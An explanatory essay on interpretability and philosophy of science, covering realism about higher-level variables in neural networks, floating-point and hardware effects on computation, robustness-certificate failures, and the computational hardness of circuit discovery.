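# Realism about higher-level causal variables in fully observed neural networks

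## What does it mean that a neural network is fully observed?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs suit the task, so no engineer picks them individually. The people who trained a network can look up any number in it and still not have a good explanation of how it works.

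Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, try to supply that account by describing a network in larger units than single numbers. They may propose, for instance, that a group of internal values indicates whether two objects match. Such a unit is called a higher-level variable because its value depends on many low-level quantities. Realism here is the view that some higher-level variables are there in the network whether or not anyone finds them useful. Instrumentalists treat these variables as tools for describing the network and judge them only by how well they serve prediction and control. Philosophers of science have long debated similar positions, mostly about things too small or too remote to see, but in a neural network researchers can inspect everything at the lower level.

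### Reading and setting every value

A network's computational graph specifies its operations, its weights and the order in which values pass between operations. Most networks arrange the operations in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. A typical unit in a layer multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The result is an activation, a value computed inside the network for a given input. After training, the activations vary with the input, but the weights normally stay fixed.

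In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work through a small network with four inputs. Two units in its first layer compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). If x1 is 5 and x2 is 3, their activations are 2 and 0. If x1 and x2 are both 4, both activations are 0. Anyone with the weights can check this by hand. A large language model has far more units and several other kinds of operation, but its computational graph is just as explicit.

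A researcher who has the graph and the weights can record every activation on any input. Running the same input again gives the same values, since the graph determines them; if the program draws random numbers, the researcher can store and reuse them. The researcher can also stop the computation partway, overwrite an activation and let the remaining steps run as usual. (How closely a chip follows the graph is a separate matter.) Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, adds that experimenters can change the connections or intervene during training. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists operations with no counterpart in a neuroscience laboratory, such as deleting or swapping whole layers of a trained model. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that researchers can also know every example used to train a network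 and the procedure that produced its weights.

Neuroscientists have no such access to brains. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. By that standard, no method has recorded a whole brain in any organism at the resolution of single neurons and single spikes. In mice, imaging reaches about a million neurons of the cortex, roughly 1 percent of the brain. Mapping the wiring requires slicing the brain after death, and data sets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare. Experimenters also cannot replay a brain's activity exactly. Neurons can spike differently in identical experiments, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes, whereas the designer of an artificial network decides how much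 randomness to include. Similarly, ecologists who remove a predator from a lake cannot return the lake to its exact earlier state and repeat the experiment with the predator left in.

Access to a network's complete graph settles questions that outside testing cannot. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two systems with the same input–output behaviour at a chosen delay. One loops values back among four noisy units, and the other passes them down a one-way chain. Their φ, a measure of how far a system's parts work as an integrated whole, is 0.28 bits for the loop and zero for the chain. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Partial recordings can also fail. In another of the paper's cases, mechanisms whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits produce identical data. A researcher with the complete graph can tell such mechanisms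 apart because the graph shows the loops. Complete access is less common than talk of "open" networks suggests, and outsiders often see only a commercial model's outputs, so "fully observed" describes what someone who has the graph can observe.

### Causal models and a first higher-level variable

Researchers define higher-level variables using causal models, an idea borrowed from statistics and philosophy. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. A computational graph fits this definition because its inputs and activations are variables, and the arithmetic at each unit provides the functions. Geiger and colleagues describe running such a model as reading the values at the start and working forward to the end.

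An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, or replaces the function that produces it, and lets the rest of the system run as usual. If a researcher fixes an activation at 1, it no longer depends on anything upstream, and any resulting change downstream is an effect of the intervention. Intervening is more informative than only observing. When two activations rise and fall together, one may drive the other or both may depend on the same input, and setting one of them distinguishes the two cases.

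Take a piece of a network in which y = ReLU(h1 + h2), where h1 and h2 can be any numbers. Let s stand for the sum h1 + h2. No unit in the graph need have s as its activation, yet s is all that matters to y. Compare it with another candidate, the product m = h1 × h2:

| h1 | h2 | sum s | product m | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| −1 | 6 | 5 | −6 | 5 |
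| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

A researcher can change h1 and h2 in any way that keeps s at 5, and y stays at 5. Setting s to 5 therefore has a definite effect on y, even though there are endless ways to do it. Setting m to 6 has no definite effect on y, because m is 6 in both the first row and the last, but their outputs differ.

Replacing h1 and h2 by s is an example of coarse-graining, which means treating many low-level states as one higher-level state. The units that compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) can also be coarse-grained. Their activations are equal exactly when x1 and x2 are equal, so an observer can replace the pair with a variable that has two values, "same" and "different". Causal abstraction, the formal test for a good replacement, requires that intervening and then coarse-graining give the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening.

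### The older debate about unobservables

Most of the philosophical literature on realism concerns scientific theories and the unobservable things they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides the realist position into three claims. The first, about the world, is that what science investigates exists independently of minds. The second, about language, is that statements about protons mean what they appear to mean and are true or false. The third, about knowledge, is that the best theories, taken literally, give us knowledge of protons as well as planets. The best-known argument for realism is Hilary Putnam's, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth.

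Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980) set out the most influential alternative to realism, constructive empiricism. On this view, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true, and a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. Traditional instrumentalists treat talk of protons as a calculating device with no literal meaning, whereas van Fraassen takes it literally and leaves open whether it is true. *What is Scientific Realism?* (Chakravartty and van Fraassen, 2018) returns to this point, arguing that someone can read the language of science literally, with objective truth conditions, without being a scientific realist. Van Fraassen answers the no-miracles argument by saying that the success of surviving theories is unsurprising, because theories compete and the unsuccessful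 ones disappear.

Much then depends on what "observable" means. Van Fraassen applies the word only to what people can perceive with their unaided senses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, the moons of Jupiter qualify because a person who travelled close enough would see them. Cells do not qualify, because a person using a microscope sees an image and may stay agnostic about what produces it. Ian Hacking objected with the example of a machine that makes grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes. The smallest are too small to see unaided, but microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles all show the right shape, which we know because we made the grids that way. Van Fraassen replied that saying we made them that way assumes what is in dispute.

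By this strict standard, nobody has observed an activation either. A researcher sees only digits on a screen, and a constructive empiricist could stay agnostic about the voltages in the chip that produced them. But most scientific usage counts whatever instruments can detect as "observable", and a better reason to think the dispute has little relevance here is that nobody posits the computational graph to explain the digits, the way physicists posit protons to explain what their instruments show. Engineers wrote down the graph's operations, training filled in its weights, and its activations are by definition what those operations yield for a given input. Lindsay observes that neuroscientists often blame a failed account on a region that the electrodes missed, but a researcher studying a fully observed network cannot do so.

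A constructive empiricist who accepts the values of h1 and h2 can hardly be agnostic about whether they add up to 5, so the sum s gives the traditional antirealist nothing more to doubt. If realism is belief in unobservable things, then a network examined at the level of its graph contains nothing to be a realist about, and the two sides appear to have nothing left to debate.

### What is left to disagree about

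That conclusion is premature because existence is only half of the question. The chapter *Realism/Anti-Realism* separates the claim that certain things exist from the claim that they exist independently of minds, and notes that the controversy over unobservables has mainly concerned existence. Full access to a network answers the doubts about existence but doesn't settle the question of independence. We can calculate s, but we can also calculate m, h1 − h2 and any number of other functions of the same two activations, and somebody has to choose which of them to treat as a unit.

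The special sciences, such as biology and neuroscience, faced the same shift earlier, because much of what they study is visible to the naked eye or under an ordinary microscope. Realists and their opponents in those fields can disagree about simplification instead. For example, anatomists sort neurons into types, although no two neurons of a type branch in quite the same way. A traditional realist will say that the type marks a real division and that the neglected differences do not matter to the phenomenon. An opponent will say that what matters depends on what the investigators want to explain or change, so the type depends partly on them as well as on the cells. The opponent's case rests partly on the way brains change with experience and under experiment. That part does not apply to a trained network with fixed weights, which an experimenter can run a million times without changing it.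 But the argument from simplification still applies, because nobody can think about a billion weights at once, and any description that a person can use leaves out nearly all of them.

Human choice in grouping is compatible with realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anjan Chakravartty's position that properties can be independent of minds even where scientists sort them into kinds by convention. But a realist about networks must claim more than that s exists. They must claim that facts about the network itself make s a better variable than its alternatives. The table gives this some support, since m fails because of how the graph computes y, regardless of anyone's preferences. An instrumentalist can reply that the comparison took y as the thing to predict. If the next unit had computed ReLU(h1 × h2), the product would have passed and the sum would have failed, and in a large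 network many later units use the same activations in different ways.

Explanations usually cite causes, and causal claims involve counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. In van Fraassen's account of explanation, the truth of a counterfactual depends on what the speaker keeps fixed. "If Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion" is true if we keep the fuse attached to the gunpowder, but false if we keep fixed that Tom, who dreads explosions, would only ever light a disconnected fuse. Interventions on a network remove most of this dependence on the speaker, because whoever sets h1 to 4 has specified exactly what changes and what stays the same. But interventions do not determine which of the many true counterfactuals belong in an explanation.

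Geiger and colleagues open their paper by imagining that the sciences of the mind had "free, unconstrained observational and experimental access to brains", including the power to record and alter neural activity at any level of detail. They ask what work would remain, and note that many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that good explanations would still be far off. We often have this kind of access to artificial networks already, "limited only by the computational tractability of the tools we use to study them". Experience with these networks so far supports the pessimistic view. Lindsay concludes that recording technology was never the only bottleneck, since researchers with complete low-level knowledge of a network can still struggle to find a satisfying account of its mechanism.

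These researchers may lack a fact about the network that they have yet to find, or they may lack a useful way to divide it into parts. The first reading fits the position that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls mechanistic realism, which holds that the network implements a particular algorithm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a complex system has one natural division into parts regardless of what we are trying to explain. A neuron's firing can be described as a single step in one mechanism or as a whole mechanism of ion channels, and neither description is more real. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

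Even in the small example, seeing every number in the graph does not settle whether any grouping of the low-level quantities is correct independently of our purposes. The sum s predicts y perfectly, but so does a coarser variable that treats all sums of zero or below as one value, since they all give y = 0. A researcher who only wants to forecast y can use the coarser variable. Another who wants to know how far h1 must rise before y changes needs s, and a third who suspects a fault in h1 needs h1 and h2 separately.

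## Does the computational graph describe what the hardware actually does?

The computational graph describes what the hardware does closely but not exactly. A researcher who works out ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 by hand uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A chip moves electric charge through transistors, and several layers of software and circuit design keep its results close to the hand calculation. Each layer has its own description, which specifies only some details of a run.

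| Level | What a description at this level settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Function over real numbers | The exact output for every input | How to store numbers with endless digits |
| Floating-point arithmetic | The rounded result of each single addition or multiplication | The order of the additions in a long sum |
| Kernel (the program for one operation) | The order of the additions | The machine instructions, and sometimes the precision |
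| Compiled program | The machine instructions | How the circuits carry them out |
| Chip logic | The zeros and ones that pass between gates | Voltages, timing and temperature |

"Computational graph" can refer to either of the top two rows. Researchers usually reason about a graph as if its values were real numbers, then run it in floating point.

### Rounding

A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format rounds to 1250. Double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, keeps about 16 digits, and single precision, which uses 32 bits, keeps about 7. Language models often run on 16-bit numbers,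 which keep even fewer.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. Take the numbers 0.1, 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) and −1e20. Their true sum is 0.1, but double precision gives two answers:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Near 1e20, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart, so in the first line 0.1 + 1e20 rounds to 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1. A unit in a network adds up its incoming products, but the graph doesn't specify the order of addition. If these three numbers were the products, the activation would be 0 or 0.1 depending on that order. The result can also depend on precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, worked from left to right, is 0 in single precision and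 1 in double.

Such errors usually amount to faint noise, but a network can also compute with them. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes networks built only from linear layers, which take weighted sums and have no ReLU or similar function after them. Over real numbers, any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. In single precision, however, results with magnitudes below about 10^−38 can turn into zero, depending on the software's settings, and this makes even addition nonlinear at that scale. If that limit is *min*, the true sum of 2.5 *min*, −1.6 *min* and 1 *min* is 1.9 *min*. Adding the first two first gives 0.9 *min*, which becomes zero, so the total is 1 *min*. Adding the last two first gives −0.6 *min*, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5 *min*.

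The researchers scaled the activations down into this range and trained the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With backpropagation, the usual training method, it classified 92 percent of the test images correctly. Backpropagation uses calculus to work out how each weight affects the error, and the software that does this doesn't account for the jump to zero. The researchers then trained the same network with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and measures the results, and it reached 96.7 percent. The network's graph, read over real numbers, provably computes a linear function, but the running network computes a nonlinear one.

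Rounding can also change which weights training produces. The ReLU function has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Backpropagation needs a slope at every point, so the software has to pick one at zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, pick 0. Over real numbers, with random starting weights and a random step size, training provably has probability zero of reaching a point where this choice matters.

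Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, tested this by training two copies of a network on MNIST with the same starting weights and the same sequence of data. One copy used a ReLU slope of 0 at an input of zero, and the other used a slope of 1. Their weights matched exactly until step 65, when the input to one of the ReLUs was exactly zero, and then suddenly diverged. In theory, such an input has probability zero, but it occurred because a sum that would be tiny over the real numbers can round to exactly zero.

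The effect depends heavily on precision. For a similar network, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights and checked whether the choice of slope changed the adjustments that backpropagation calculated for any batch of training images. It did for every set at 16 bits, 40 percent at 32 bits and none at 64 bits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, switching the slope from 0 to 1 lowered a network's accuracy from about 75 percent to 63 percent in one run and 55 percent in another. The default of 0 gave the most stable training, which helps explain why so few people had noticed the effect.

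### The order of additions

Floating-point rules determine the result of each addition but not the order of additions in a long sum. That order depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). To save time, a kernel may split a sum of several thousand products among the GPU's cores and then add up the subtotals. Splitting the sum differently changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the rounding.

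Thinking Machines Lab measured how much this can affect a language model's output. Its engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, at temperature zero. At that setting the software always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so chance should play no role. They got 80 different completions, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations were presumably almost equally probable, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one ranked first. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts could then diverge further.

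The answers varied because the server's workload varied. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and the kernels divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answers users got depended on how busy the server was. For a given workload, the kernels that a language model needs for generating text normally add in a fixed order. When the engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit, which is evidence against the popular explanation that the order of the additions varies because the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order.

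The engineers rewrote the kernels to be batch-invariant, meaning that the order of additions for one request does not depend on the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another group built on these kernels in SGLang, a system for running language models.

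As a causal model, the graph was missing a variable. An experimenter could hold the weights and the prompt fixed, change only the number of other requests on the server, and get a different text. Batch size isn't the only such variable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve settings that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy and answer length varied between settings even though the software always chose the most probable token. Switching to 32-bit numbers greatly reduced this variation. Models that write long chains of reasoning were especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token could lead to a different chain and a different answer.

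Two programs can also produce different numbers when running what everybody regards as one network. Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own answers, and commonly one program generates the answers while another adjusts the weights. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the numerical mismatch made training collapse partway through unless the engineers corrected for it. Once both programs produced identical bits, training went smoothly without the correction.

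### The compiler

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions. It may reorganise the program to make it faster, but the results should stay the same or nearly so. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which the results changed substantially. On Google's TPUs, the company's Claude models calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens in a 16-bit format, but the compiler's default settings allowed it to carry out some operations in 32 bits for speed. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token dropped out of consideration.

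Engineers noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault, a compiler bug. The bug affected an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens by approximation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, although the same code worked correctly on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models. The company switched to an exact version of the operation, which was slightly slower.

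Both faults affected the step that picks a token from the network's output, so they lay just outside the network itself. But a compiler also translates the network's own operations, and a graph doesn't rule out a similar fault there. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The compiler also translates any code that records activations, so adding such code could change the run that a researcher wants to observe. Comparing the outputs with and without the recording code is a simple check.

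### Gates and voltages

Machine instructions run on logic gates, small groups of transistors whose output voltage normally sits near one of two extremes. Engineers read one extreme as 0 and the other as 1. This reading works because they follow design rules that exclude certain ways of connecting gates and usually require a clock, so that one part of a circuit uses another's output only after its voltage has settled.

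Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, dropped these rules. The experiment used a block of 100 cells on a chip with rewritable connections, where each cell could perform a simple logical function. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with no clock or outside components to measure time. This was hard because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts at least a tenth of a millisecond. An evolutionary algorithm started from 50 random configurations, tested each one on the real chip and bred the next generation mainly from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones without visible errors.

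Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and the circuit needed only 32 of them. Several of those 32 had no wired path to the output, so on the logic diagram they could not affect it. Yet holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also began to make errors when the chip was several degrees warmer or cooler than it had been during evolution. The best configuration lost about 7 percent of its score when it was moved to a different part of the same chip.

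Neural networks are much less likely to depend on a chip's physics in this way, partly because of how people train them. Thompson's algorithm scored the behaviour of the chip itself, so any physical effect that raised the score could survive. OpenAI's evolution strategies scored the program with rounding included, and the trained network used that rounding. Backpropagation calculates its adjustments from the graph, which leaves out physical details such as power-supply wiring. Large models also routinely run on thousands of chips, so a network that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would fail on the others.

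### Programs as mathematics and as physical processes

In the late 1980s, computer scientists argued about the gap between programs and machines in a dispute over program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In *Program Verification*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that the idea confuses algorithms with programs. He held that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that proofs can't guarantee what a program will cause a machine to do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

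Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter with ten signatories, replied on behalf of the field that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee, and that formal methods already covered compilers, operating systems and hardware as well as programs. Fetzer responded below the letter that compilers and hardware are physical systems too, and that only experience can reveal how a physical system behaves. Fetzer held that absolute verification, which is conclusive, doesn't apply to physical systems, so they allow only relative verification, which is inconclusive. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and said the objection was to pursuing it in the belief that it provides certainty.

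Computer scientists still disagree about how much this matters. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers the argument by appealing to how well mathematics describes the physical world. The blogger egdaylight, whose view is closer to Fetzer's, distinguishes the program on paper or on a screen from the program stored in a particular computer. On this view, mathematics can at best describe a model of the stored program.

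Fetzer's distinction seems right, and less damaging than it sounded. A proof about a compiler or a chip design moves the gap between description and machine down a level, where it may be much narrower. No proof closes the gap entirely, because someone still has to check whether the actual chip behaves as the lowest-level description requires. The same is true of the calculations behind a bridge, and people have good reason to rely on those.

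"Known exactly" has the same two meanings for a neural network. Given a graph, its weights, an input and rules for the arithmetic, the activations follow mathematically, and a researcher can only get them wrong by miscalculating. The claim that a particular chip produced those activations is empirical. The evidence for it is usually excellent, but the claim can still be false. Engineers wrote the Qwen3 graph themselves, but they still relied on it as a theory of what the server would do. The graph allowed only one completion and the server produced 80 different ones, which showed that the theory was incomplete.

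A description of the network is therefore exact only at a particular level. The rounding rules, the order of every addition and the compiled program together determine the network's behaviour to the last bit. But the program only approximates the function over real numbers, and running it reveals almost nothing about the hardware's voltages.

The computational graph is a coarse-graining of the hardware's activity, much as the sum s = h1 + h2 is a coarse-graining of h1 and h2. The graph treats many voltage patterns as the same stored number and many orders of addition as the same sum. How good a coarse-graining the graph is depends partly on how much error a formal test of causal abstraction allows. Because both are coarse-grainings, one could argue that higher-level variables such as s deserve the same standing as the graph.

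One clear difference between the two cases is that engineers work to make the graph fit the hardware, and nobody does the same for s. Engineers use clocks and follow a shared standard for rounding. Anthropic holds its versions of Claude on different chips to strict standards of equivalence. When the graph doesn't fit the hardware, engineers treat this as a fault and repair the machine or the program. But if s stopped summarising h1 and h2 after further training, researchers would drop the variable and leave the network alone.

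### When small errors are small enough

For much research on networks, it is enough to reply that rounding errors are tiny and that engineers can measure and remove them. If an activation is 2 on one input and 0 on another, ordinary rounding won't overturn the finding that they differ. Researchers need to be more careful when a small error can push a value across a threshold and change the result.

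Proofs of robustness are a good test because they set an exact boundary. A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of it. Verification software tries to prove this, typically by treating the network as a function over real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for networks that passed such a proof but failed when run. They took 32 test images from each of two collections and dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then searched within the certified distance for a version that the running network would classify differently.

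Jia and Rinard repeated the search for five standard ways of computing one type of layer, which made 320 cases, and succeeded in 82. The search succeeded in 32 of 64 cases for the method with the largest rounding errors and in 8 of 64 for the most reliable one. All five methods were supposed to implement the same network, but they observe that nobody had specified that network down to the last bit, so it was unclear which of the five programs the proof was about.

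These failures began with artificially dimmed images at the edge of what the verifier would accept. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports failures for unaltered test images. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that uses a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The certifier's own calculations were exact, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network. Murray found failures for all three networks tested, but at first only for specially constructed images and at distances from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At distances people use in practice, such as 0.3, a search found no failures among the certified test images.

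Murray then altered the networks. For the one trained on MNIST, Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Over real numbers, the two changes almost cancel. In floating point, adding the small signal to such a large number loses precision, and the rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search now found failures for 24 of those approved. For the other two networks, it found failures for 204 and 370 images.

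A certifier that works with real numbers can't distinguish the altered networks from the originals. Szász and colleagues prove the stronger result that someone who controls the weights can build a network that matches its real-number description on most systems but behaves quite differently on one. Whether rounding errors are small therefore depends on the particular network, and somebody has to check.

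Small errors cannot overturn a conclusion that holds by a margin wider than a reliable limit on those errors. Murray calculates such a limit for every input within the certified distance. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and, on most networks, few of the others. The condition fails for near ties, such as the one at the 103rd token of the Feynman texts, and is hard to meet wherever early differences affect later steps.

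Higher-level variables can also depend on near ties. For example, the earlier variable with the values "same" and "different" summarises ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). If earlier layers compute x1 as 0.1 + 0.2 and x2 as 0.3, the two are equal over the real numbers. In double precision, x1 is larger by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the first activation isn't zero and the variable has the value "different". The researcher can fix this by counting activations below some threshold as zero, but then has to choose the threshold.

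Batch-invariant kernels make a network round the same way every time, which makes runs repeatable but brings them no closer to the function over real numbers. If a network uses only whole-number multiples of a fixed step, the chip can add them in any order without rounding errors, as long as the totals stay within range. Jia and Rinard recommend such networks for verification, though they note that there has been much less research on how to train them.

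### One intervention, many physical changes

The difference between levels also affects what it means to change a network. Interpretability researchers often overwrite an activation during a run, which they call activation patching. When they set h1 to 4, they give a new value to a variable in a program. In a 32-bit format, the number 4 is a particular pattern of 32 bits, but each bit can be any voltage within a range, and the pattern can be stored in any of billions of places in memory. The physical change will therefore differ from run to run and from chip to chip. The researcher doesn't choose between these physical changes, and all of them count as setting h1 to 4.

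Many physical states can count as the same activation value, which causes no trouble as long as they all have the same effect on later activations. Likewise, all the ways of producing a given sum s have the same effect on y. Activations meet this requirement, apart from rounding, because engineers have made sure that the exact voltage and the place in memory don't matter. Nobody had done this for Thompson's circuit, where holding a cell constant had effects that didn't travel along any wire on the diagram.

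Many physical changes also correspond to no patch. Warming a chip doesn't set any activation to a particular value, and neither does holding a voltage halfway between the levels that represent 0 and 1. The graph doesn't predict what happens in such cases, so "any activation can be changed at will" describes control over the program rather than the hardware.

Even a properly specified patch does not determine the batch size or which kernels run. Suppose a researcher patches h1 while running one prompt at a time and finds that a model's answer changes from "Queens" to "New York City". If the original answer came from a run with 32 prompts in a batch, the difference in batch size may have changed the answer, rather than the patch. The researcher needs to rerun the unpatched network under the same conditions as the patched one before attributing the change to h1.

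## What remains unknown when every weight and activation can be read?

Suppose a researcher has a network's exact graph, runs it under fixed conditions so that its activations repeat bit for bit, and can read or overwrite any of them. More than the choice of coarse-graining can still be hidden, because people use "hidden" in at least three senses and full access deals with only one.

A fact is unobserved if nobody has measured it or could deduce it from existing measurements. The activity of most neurons in a living mouse is unobserved. A fact is uncomputed if it follows from what people already know but nobody has worked it out, like the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied. A quantity is unselected if researchers could easily compute it but nobody has picked it out from countless others as worth treating as a unit. The sum s = h1 + h2 was unselected until someone wrote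 it down.

Full access lets researchers observe everything in a network's computational graph, but they can't work out everything that follows from it, and the graph doesn't contain every relevant fact about the network. So we can't conclude from full access that only the selection of higher-level variables remains.

### Consequences that nobody has worked out

Running a network once gives its output for one input, but many questions concern all possible inputs. A developer might ask whether any prompt would make a language model reveal a password. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, 10^1,000 prompts would remain. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that tested 10^20 prompts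 a second, together they would test about 10^118 prompts in 10^18 seconds, which is over twice the age of the universe.

Nobody can read the activations for a prompt that has not been run. Random sampling estimates averages well but can easily miss exceptions. If a million random prompts reveal no password, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three prompts in a million would reveal one. But even at a rate of one in a billion, 10^4,690 prompts would reveal one.

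A proof can cover many inputs at once, as robustness certificates do. Finding one can be very hard, however, even for a network with simple weights. Let the inputs a and b each be 0 or 1, and consider three small pieces of a network:

- ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if a and b are both 1, so it computes "and".
- 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it computes "or".
- 1 − a swaps 0 and 1, so it computes "not".

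Anyone can connect such pieces into a network that computes any formula of logic, such as the full list of conditions that a school timetable has to meet. Some input then makes the output 1 exactly when an acceptable timetable exists. Deciding whether there is such an input is called the satisfiability problem. It is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed solution is quick to check but that a quick method of finding one in every case exists only if P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. Somebody could therefore know every weight in this network, all of them 1 or −1, and have no practical way to learn whether its output is ever 1.

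### The cost of finding a circuit

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the graph that they propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. They might ask whether some set of ten units out of 1,000 is enough to produce the network's answer on a given input. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 such sets, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about eight million years to test them all.

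A cleverer search might avoid most of these tests. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses many such queries for multilayer perceptrons. These are plain layered networks like the small examples above, and they also form part of large language models. Some of the queries have quick general methods, but many do not.

| What the researcher wants to find | Is there a quick general method? |
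|---|---|
| At most k units that by themselves give the network's answer on one input | No, unless P = NP |
| At most k units that do so on every input | No, unless P = NP, and probably harder still |
| At most k units whose removal changes the answer on one input | No, unless P = NP |
| At most k units that change the answer when fixed at a chosen value | No, unless P = NP |
| A circuit that gives the answer on one input and has at least one unit it cannot lose | Yes |
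| The units that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Yes |

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out a disagreement with the network on any input. Many of the queries stay hard even when the network has few layers, the circuit is small, or an approximate answer would be enough.

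Researchers can quickly find a circuit with at least one unit it cannot lose. They put the 1,000 units in any order and remove the first 500. If the answer stays the same, they remove the first 750 instead, and if it changes, they remove only the first 250. Halving the range each time, they need about ten tests to find a point where removing one more unit changes the answer. The units that remain just before that point form a circuit, and the next unit in the order is indispensable to it. But the circuit might still contain 900 units, most of them superfluous, and a different starting order could give a different circuit.

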